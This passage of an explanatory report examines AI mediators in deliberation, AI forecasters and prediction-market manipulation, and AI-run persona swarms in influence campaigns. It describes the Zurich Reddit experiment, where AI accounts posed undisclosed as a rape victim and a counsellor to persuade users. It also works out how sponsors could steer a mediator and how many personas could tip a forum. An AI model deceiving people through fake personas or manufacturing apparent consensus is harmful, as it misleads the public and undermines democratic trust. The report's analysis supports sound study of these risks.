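Participants also moved closer together. The team measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, and this rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the measure by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. Groups converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so mediation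 may bring people together whether a human or an AI does it.

The Sortition Foundation, which organises random selection for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for a virtual assembly. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, mistakenly describes all 5,734 participants as representative.) They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion seemed to shift in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

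A change from 39% to 51% turns a minority into a majority, so it matters whether the AI mediator caused it. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its members' views moved. But every group in the assembly used the mediator, so there is no way to tell how far opinion would have moved without it. The assembly also heard from no experts, advised no government, and led to no policy decision.

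### Later tests and an attempt to delegate deliberation

Later evidence on public acceptance is mixed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what such a system produces. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford platform whose participants rated automated moderation about as highly as human moderation, but the automated moderator managed the conversation and did not write a joint position.

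*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate in people's absence. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins deliberations that seem relevant. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then selects the winning statement from the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that looks most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

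The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform. If a model fills gaps in its information about people with its own default responses, a hundred agents may contribute far fewer than a hundred views. This would be another case of correlated error, and it would look like public agreement.

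### Polis in Taiwan and Kentucky

Polis, an older open-source platform, works without a language model. People write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements, but they cannot reply to them. The software groups people with similar voting records and highlights statements that every group supports. This is a form of bridging, like the ranking in Community Notes. One of the scores Polis uses multiplies the groups' approval rates. A statement with 90% approval in one group and 20% in another scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a statement with 60% in both scores 0.36.

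Polis and the Habermas Machine have complementary weaknesses. Polis counts real votes on sentences that participants wrote, but as Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, it captures little of the reasoning behind them. It also produces a map of agreement and disagreement that somebody still has to interpret. The Habermas Machine takes in the reasons and produces a finished text, but models write the text and predict the votes that select it.

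Polis has also had more influence on policy. In 2015 the vTaiwan project, which volunteers ran with government support, used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on points such as passenger insurance and proper licences for drivers. The government later drew on these points in rules that let ride-hailing services operate with licensed drivers. The consultation did not bind ministers, so they could ignore results they disliked.

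In early 2025 the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 statements and more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used language models to sort the statements by topic and summarise where residents agreed. The results went into local planning as advice. Agreement was very high on many statements, but people easily agree with pleasant ideas when no cost is attached, so this is weak evidence of which ideas residents would pay for.

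The AI summaries are the most disputed part of this approach. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of language models on Polis to show that models can summarise opinions effectively, while *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) cites the same study to warn that models may neglect minorities.

That paper reports the broadest test so far. It collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, had 18 language models summarise them, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result. A model trained for the task scored the summaries because human raters could not check every summary against every opinion. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, although general-purpose models did much worse. The direction of the bias is therefore more credible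 than any precise estimate of its size.

The Habermas Machine did better on this point in small groups. Minorities made up 29% of participants, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The initial statements favoured the majority's position, minority members objected, and the revised statements moved towards the minority's view. Summaries of thousands of comments usually aren't revised in response to objections. The weights are also based only on where a text falls between "agree" and "disagree", so they would not detect the loss of an unusual reason or a proposal that fits neither side.

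### How the same machine could serve a sponsor

The machine's most valuable component is the model that predicts what each person will endorse. The machine's designers use this model to search for wording that a divided group can accept. A sponsor could first discard every draft that conflicts with the sponsor's aim and then run the same search on the rest. The group would genuinely approve of the winning draft, even though it would be the most acceptable version of a policy the sponsor had already chosen.

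In the bus lane example, the operator can change the result just by removing statement B before the vote. C then beats A by 5 to 4, so the winner changes from a rush-hour lane to no lane, although nobody has altered a ranking. Participants would have trouble noticing, because they write in private and see only the drafts the machine shows them. There is no documented case of a sponsor doing this with an AI mediator. But the experiments show that the search finds wording people endorse, and that those who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group. Later work on AI persuasion makes the risk more plausible.

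Choosing the question gives control at an even earlier stage. In the UK experiments, the researchers wrote 175 example questions, a language model generated candidates from them, and the researchers screened the results. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a city that asks residents "Where should the new road go?" leaves out the option of not building it. The designers say a fair set of drafts should reflect the range of opinion in the group, but admit that the original machine did nothing to ensure this beyond removing exact duplicates. They leave open who should train and run such a system.

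Minority views are easier to lose in larger groups. One dissenter in a group of five has a fifth of the votes, but 80 residents of one street are 1% of 8,000 participants. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in a very large group could produce short, bland statements, and that people cannot easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes any that nobody expressed. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the result at every level. But if two people at every table held the same view and each table's statement omitted it, a view held by 200 people would be missing from the later rounds.

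Invented participants are a proven problem in public consultation. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Most of the fake comments were crude, repetitive texts that predated modern language models. An AI system could now give each invented citizen a distinct opinion and a reason for it.

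The voting rules offer limited protection against fake participants. In the bus lane example, two invented residents who rank B first, C second and A third would make B the winner. On Polis, a fake bloc large enough to form its own group could veto a popular statement. Approval rates of 90% and 80% in two real groups give a score of 0.72, but a third group with 10% approval would reduce it to 0.072.

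The designers acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input and that repeat users may learn to manipulate it. They propose testing it with simulated attackers, detecting insincere opinions and rewarding honesty. These remain research proposals, and detecting insincerity may also exclude real people with unusual views.

### Whether AI should stay out of the decision

In *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, Parent (2026) argues that generative AI should not be directly involved in decisions. Companies keep their training data secret, so the public cannot check it for bias. A model's explanation of its answer is a plausible justification that may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Officials can blame the system for a bad decision, or blame the employee who was supposed to check it, even though proper checking would take as long as doing the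 work. Parent adds that people trust a decision partly because they helped make it, so a process without them would lack legitimacy even if its answer were perfect.

Others object to the goal of consensus itself. The 2026 paper *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted to steer discussion towards consensus, and that a machine built to maximise consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason with each other. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation, which private exchanges with a machine do little to build.

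The designers accept that private mediation may sacrifice trust and empathy. In response to concerns about consensus, they say that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They also describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can reject. Enríquez and colleagues similarly support using AI for summaries, translation and moderation but would keep it "at arm's length" from formal decisions.

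The boundary between proposing and deciding is weaker than this suggests, since removing one proposal changed the outcome in the bus lane example. Parent's argument is strongest against the models that write drafts and predict votes, because outsiders cannot reconstruct what they did. It is much weaker against the Schulze count, which anyone with the rankings can repeat. He proposes instead a public map of issues, proposals and arguments, which AI would help people understand and add to. Such maps have worked well in meetings with a trained mapmaker, but he acknowledges that they worked poorly when participants had to build them alone. A more practical compromise would let AI draft statements, let participants add their own, and count only the votes people actually cast in the final choice.

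### Which safeguards address which risk

Random selection is the best protection against fake participants, because the organiser contacts the people and nobody can join by opening another account. It also prevents an organised group from signing up large numbers of its own members. But it gives up the mass participation that makes AI attractive, and people who decline an invitation can still skew the sample. Verifying that each account belongs to one resident would allow more people to take part, with some loss of privacy. It would not stop a real resident from submitting opinions written by a campaign.

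Publishing all the statements and anonymous votes would let outsiders recount the result and compare an AI summary with the data behind it. For the Habermas Machine, the operator would also have to publish the rejected drafts and the predicted rankings, because these would reveal a biased selection. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about themselves. This matters most for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences language models may predict less accurately. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a "democratic system card" that describes what such a tool does. Its example card for the Habermas Machine shows that the machine does not inform participants about the issue. Such a card helps people decide whether to trust a process, but they would still need the data to detect manipulation.

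Minority reports would address the loss of dissenting views more directly than better summaries would. An organiser could run the same drafting process separately for those who rejected the final statement and publish both texts with the number of people behind each. This would take little extra work, although someone would have to set a minimum group size for a separate report. The round of criticism in the UK experiments suggests that minorities can improve a text by objecting to it, but no test has compared that with giving them a separate statement.

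Independent choice of the question is the only one of these safeguards that limits a sponsor before deliberation starts. A randomly selected panel could set the question, or participants could have the right to replace it, even with "Should this project happen at all?" Polis offers part of this protection because participants write the statements, but its organisers still choose the topic and can screen what people submit. A separate body with its own budget and no stake in the outcome could review those choices.

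## Forecasting crowds and prediction markets with AI participants

Unlike most people who write fact-checks or group statements, forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, so organisers can pay them for accuracy instead of approval. In a forecasting tournament, entrants submit probabilities and a formula scores them after the event. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. AI systems now take part in both, and in 2026 they became roughly as accurate as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Their forecasts can warn the public or help an attacker. Market prices can also reveal secrets, and traders can profit by making an event happen.

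### How tournaments and markets combine forecasts

Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21, while saying 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The forecasting site Metaculus combines forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which gives a careless entrant as much weight as an expert. A market weights people by the money they risk, and traders who are often wrong gradually run out of money.

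Small markets often lack someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which an automated market maker always quotes a price. Call the number of contracts sold on outcome i qᵢ, and let b be a constant that the sponsor chooses. The market maker tracks a running total:

cost = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, each trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises the cost function b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b), where qⱼ is the number of outstanding shares in outcome j and b is a constant set by the sponsor. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes. A larger b makes the price harder to move but also raises the sponsor's maximum loss, which is b ln 2 on a yes-or-no question.

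Suppose a manipulator wants to push the price of "yes" from 50% to 90%. Moving the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 takes b ln 9, or about 2.20b, contracts. The market maker's cost function rises from b ln 2 to b ln 10, so the manipulator pays b ln 5, or about 1.61b. If the true chance is still 50%, the contracts are worth about 1.10b on average, and the expected loss is about 0.51b. With b set at $1,000, the manipulator pays about $1,609 and loses about $511 on average.

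### Whether manipulation pays for its own correction

Hanson and others have argued that manipulators subsidise better-informed traders, and the arithmetic supports this. A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy 2.20b "no" contracts and bring the price back to that level. The contracts cost 0.59b and are worth 1.10b on average, so the trader expects to gain 0.51b, exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had an incentive to distort the price, but the other traders offset their influence and prices were no less accurate.

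Correcting a manipulated price depends on other traders knowing that it is wrong. A trader who sees the price jump cannot easily tell whether a manipulator or an insider moved it, and may mistake manipulation for inside information and leave the price alone or follow it. AI traders that treat the price as evidence could all make this mistake at once. In a 2025 field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities, were harder to manipulate. AI forecasters could supply such probabilities cheaply, provided they do not base them on the market price.

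The subsidy also fails to deter someone who stands to gain more outside the market. An expected loss of $511 is a low price for a headline about a candidate's rising chances. During the 2012 US presidential election, one trader on the exchange Intrade lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney, whose price stayed higher there than on rival exchanges. The trader's motive remains unknown.

The argument breaks down completely if the manipulator can influence the event. The 2.20b contracts cost an average of 73 cents each, so anyone who can raise the true chance above 73% makes a profit, and the traders who "corrected" the price pay for it. (The large exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers and have no b. There, the cost of moving a price depends on the offers already waiting, but the same incentives apply.)

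### AI against human forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems took second and fifth place in a field of hundreds. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million. But the best human forecasters do not necessarily enter the cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with one of the start-ups, Preseen.

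Metaculus also runs bot tournaments, which allow a stricter comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions and used the 99 that the Pros had also answered to compare the ten best bots, as a team, with the ten Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season with such a comparison:

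| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero would mean equal accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. The spring result has a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so it is consistent with a modest lead for either side. Individual Pros have kept more of an advantage, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

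The most ambitious claim comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, a statistical test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. This result does not prove equality, and the institute had to extrapolate because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to that old baseline, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has a stake in the answer. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

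### New information or repeated errors

Half of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price with each question. A system that repeats the price will score well but adds no information. Dominus (2026) checked the results as of 11 August and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they received. After correcting for multiple comparisons, none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

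In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the market price. Every two days they saved what four search services returned for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, and later gave the saved pages to several language models. On the 144 questions they could score, every model was less accurate than the market. The average of four models' forecasts was only as accurate as the best model. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. A new source of evidence may help a forecasting crowd more than another model reading the same pages.

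Combining different models can still help if their errors differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two made nearly the same predictions. The researchers work for the forecasting start-up Mantic. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which biases its score upward.

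Averaging more forecasts from one system soon brings diminishing returns. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a sharp gain from averaging five forecasts instead of one, but only a modest further gain from fifteen. Adding weak forecasters can make a team much less accurate. In the summer tournament, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Correlated errors alone would have made the extra bots useless rather than harmful, so the drop probably reflects how inaccurate many of them were.

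Mixed human-AI crowds have produced small gains so far. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combined language models with an external forecast on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the external forecast's 0.076, but a weighted combination reached 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80 to 4.90). The model's forecasts evidently contained information that the external forecast lacked.

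Other studies gave people an AI assistant. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which assistance improved people's accuracy even when the assistant's instructions made it overconfident, so the cause of the gain is unclear. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 human-only teams of three with 14 teams that had a language model, 77 people in all. It found that the members' abilities, rather than the model's benchmark scores, predicted how well the mixed teams did. The sample is small, and the people who reasoned along with the model may already have been better forecasters.

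### Foreknowledge for an attacker

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Cheap forecasts could help a health ministry prepare for an outbreak, and Mantic has already worked for the British government. A hostile government could use the same service to judge when its target will be least prepared. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects the technology to do good but has some worries. It also reports warnings about Russia or China building better systems. The risk is still hypothetical, as no attacker is publicly known to have relied on an AI forecaster.

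Conditional forecasts, such as how soon troops would move if a border closed, would be the most useful kind to both a minister and an attacker. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought in late 2026 that the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. Progress on conditional questions would therefore matter more for dual use than another win in a forecasting cup.

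### Leaked plans and paid outcomes

Most of the concerns about prediction markets came up over the Policy Analysis Market before it opened. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned it to forecast political and military events in the Middle East, and Hanson helped design it. Sample screens on its website used the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example. On 28 July 2003, two senators denounced the market as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Its defenders pointed out that stakes of tens of dollars could hardly finance an attack, but small stakes also give people with valuable information little reason to trade. Neither argument was tested, because the market never ran.

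Actual cases have since occurred on large real-money markets, some better proven than others. The clearest are fairly minor. In February 2026 Kalshi fined and banned a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on his own race. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank whose map of the front line in Ukraine was used to settle bets on Polymarket, acknowledged that an unauthorised edit had shown a Russian advance shortly before a contract settled. Public evidence does not show that the editor profited.

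In two cases, prosecutors have charged people with using military secrets to place bets. A Polymarket account staked about $32,000 on Nicolás Maduro losing power in Venezuela and won over $400,000 after US forces seized him on 3 January 2026. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to bet. Israeli prosecutors had charged a reservist and a civilian in February with using such secrets to bet on military operations. The charges still have to be tested in court.

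Hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, María Corina Machado's price on Polymarket rose from under 4% to over 70%, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute investigated a possible leak. The timing makes a leak likely, but it does not show who leaked the information or whether that person traded.

None of these cases depended on AI, but bots that look for sudden, confident trades could copy an insider within seconds and turn a small leak into a visible price move before an operation begins. No trader is known to have arranged a killing or an attack to collect on a contract. As the map edit shows, it is much easier to cheat by changing the record that settles a bet than by changing the course of the war.

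### What US regulators had done by December 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American prediction markets. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, federal statute allows it to bar event contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities. The CFTC's 2011 rule banned the five specific categories outright without defining them, and another law firm, Cahill, says nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute. Exchanges can also certify their own contracts and list them without prior review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

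*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have kept a categorical ban, and in June it proposed a case-by-case test. The agency adopted the final rule on 4 December. It will first decide whether a contract involves a listed activity, which now means that an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. If so, it will judge whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so it was not yet in force at the end of 2026.

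Two other measures concern traders. On 23 November the CFTC adopted permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). The rules apply from 29 January 2027 and require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On 3 December the agency proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers and funding by credit card, which are not yet binding. Disputes with the states continue, mostly over sports, and the final rule could complicate them (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*).

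### How far the levers reach

Banning a contract type removes both the payout for causing the event and the price that might reveal it. Losing the public forecast matters little for assassinations but more for war, where a civilian might use the price to decide when to leave. Bans are also easy to sidestep with a related contract. A bet on whether a leader will leave office settles on the departure, so it may fall outside the new definition even if a killing or an invasion could cause the departure. Exchanges can exclude death from the terms, but traders may object when the exclusion costs them money. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) also warned that, under the June proposal, a contract could trade before the CFTC found it contrary to the public interest, because exchanges can list contracts first.

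Position limits can restrict a manipulator more than the people who correct the price. With b at $1,000, a cap of $588 per trader would stop one manipulator at a price of 72%, while the same amount would let one informed trader undo a jump to 90%. But a manipulator with three accounts could get around the cap, so the cap depends on identity checks that link accounts to people. Low limits also reduce the reward for leaking a secret or causing an event, but they pay honest experts less for what they know.

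Trade surveillance works mostly after the fact. An exchange that knows who its traders are can check whether someone who placed a suspicious bet is on a list of people who knew about an operation, but by then the target may already have learned of the operation from the price. The new reporting rules should help on registered US exchanges, but much less on offshore platforms where an account may be only a cryptocurrency wallet.

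Rules against insider trading are the most direct response to leaks, but they conflict with the market's purpose, because an insider's trade makes the price more accurate. US commodities law generally lets a farmer trade on knowledge of his own harvest but forbids federal employees to trade on secrets from their work. This boundary is sensible because officials owe their employer secrecy and may be able to influence the event being forecast.

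All these measures apply to exchanges and the people who trade there. Someone who privately asks an AI forecaster when a target will be vulnerable doesn't buy a contract or move a price, so only the company that sells the forecast could notice.

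## Influence campaigns that run thousands of AI personas

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, and a covert campaign also hides who is behind it. Governments, parties and companies ran such campaigns with paid staff long before language models existed. AI systems can now write the posts, run the accounts and hold the conversations, so a small team can pose as a large crowd. Persuasive AI also has good uses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that experiments have shown chatbots talking people out of conspiracy beliefs as well as into them, and that a cheap persuader could help a small charity compete with a rich one. There is now strong evidence that AI can persuade, but only weak evidence that covert personas have swayed an election or a large community.

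### Operators, personas and unwitting users

A Russian campaign from October 2026 shows how such operations usually divide the work among accounts. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a new X account posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts immediately shared the post, all of which Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher at Clemson University, identified as bots. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts spread those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. Linvill and several research groups attribute the videos to an operation they call Storm-1516.

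Human operators chose the target and the lie, and AI tools probably made the videos. Bots produced the first burst of activity, and influencers, whom Russian operations increasingly pay, brought an audience that trusted them. After that, the campaign depended on ordinary users repeating the claim without knowing where it came from. These users were the campaign's most valuable members because their friends had good reason to think they were sincere.

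The fifteen bots did the most routine work in this campaign. The fear is that AI personas will take over the more skilled work, such as studying the audience, inventing the stories and earning the trust that operators now pay influencers for.

### What a swarm would add

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January by 22 researchers, makes the best-known case for fearing such campaigns. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

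Each feature removes a weakness of older botnets, which mostly copied and pasted the same text. A persona with a memory could spend months discussing gardening before it mentions a candidate. Varied wording defeats detectors that look for repeated text. A swarm could also map who talks to whom, pick out receptive communities and join them using local slang. It could then test thousands of versions of a message and pass the ones people share most to its other personas.

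Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. People reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence, so a reader who mistakes one operator's thousand personas for strangers counts a thousand opinions, even though by the measure for correlated error they amount to about one. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* points out that this apparent agreement can shift beliefs and norms even when people dispute the individual claims. Fact-checking the posts would therefore miss much of the problem.

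Much of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues document fabricated news outlets, as well as deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. None of these cases is a swarm with all five features. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm "conditional claims that may materialize", and in the 2025 preprint, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term.

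### How a minority can tip a convention

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could tip a community's norms, citing an experiment on people, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different name.

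Five groups had a committed minority of less than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the new name to spread.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the change is so abrupt. Each uncommitted member remembers the last twelve meetings and uses whichever name came up more often, choosing at random if there is a tie. If 20% of the group is committed to the new name, about 1% of the others happen to meet it often enough to switch. The new name's share of the whole group rises to 20.9%, which makes further switches slightly more likely, but growth stops at about 21%. If 25% is committed, about 3% of the others switch at first. The share rises to 27.6%, then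 29.0%, then 30.1%, and by about the fifteenth round most of the group uses the new name. In this version the tipping point is 24.2%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues' simulations approach in large groups.

For personas to make up a share c of a forum that already has N members, an operator must add cN/(1 − c) of them. For 200 members and a share of 25%, that is 0.25 × 200/0.75 ≈ 67 personas. An AI system could easily run that many. If influence depends on the share of messages rather than accounts, the operator would need even fewer. When each member posts once a week and each persona posts ten times, seven personas write 70 of 270 messages, or 26%.

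However, Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to a real forum. Their participants had no prior attachment to any name and lost money whenever they failed to match, while members of a political forum often have firm opinions and may enjoy disagreeing. The experiment also paired everyone at random, but forum members choose whom to read, form factions and can ask a moderator to remove a newcomer. A bias towards the old convention raised the tipping point only slightly in the researchers' model, but the people in that model were simulated. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a larger laboratory test and describes predicting when a society will reach its threshold as a major challenge.

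AI agents may also behave differently from stubborn confederates. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of language-model agents in human groups forming shared conventions. The strength and content of the consensus did not change steadily as the share rose. A few agents sped up agreement while adapting to the language people already used. Adding more personas may therefore not give an operator more of the intended effect, although the agents in this study were not promoting a cause.

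### Persuasion in conversation

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team's accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were generic, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For a third group, another model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the comment could exploit these details. In a draft paper, the team claimed that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them.

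The comparison was weak, because the human comments were whatever other users happened to write, and people come to this forum willing to change their minds. The ethical failure was more serious. No users had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but could not enforce this advice. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The findings never passed peer review, and researchers could not responsibly repeat the experiment.

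Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much better comparison with participants' consent, though outside any real community. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

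The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accuracy hardly mattered because participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

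A covert persona must give up the speed that made the AI superior, because a stranger who produces 300 words in a second does not look human. Matching trained champions would still be remarkable for an account that costs almost nothing to run. Several personas in one thread could also divide the claims among themselves, each keeping to a believable length, but no experiment has tested this.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up after about four and a half months found no lasting effect on donations. Participants had also been paid to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few strangers on social media would talk for that long. Persistent personas might make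 up for this by talking to the same people repeatedly, but it is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### What investigators have found

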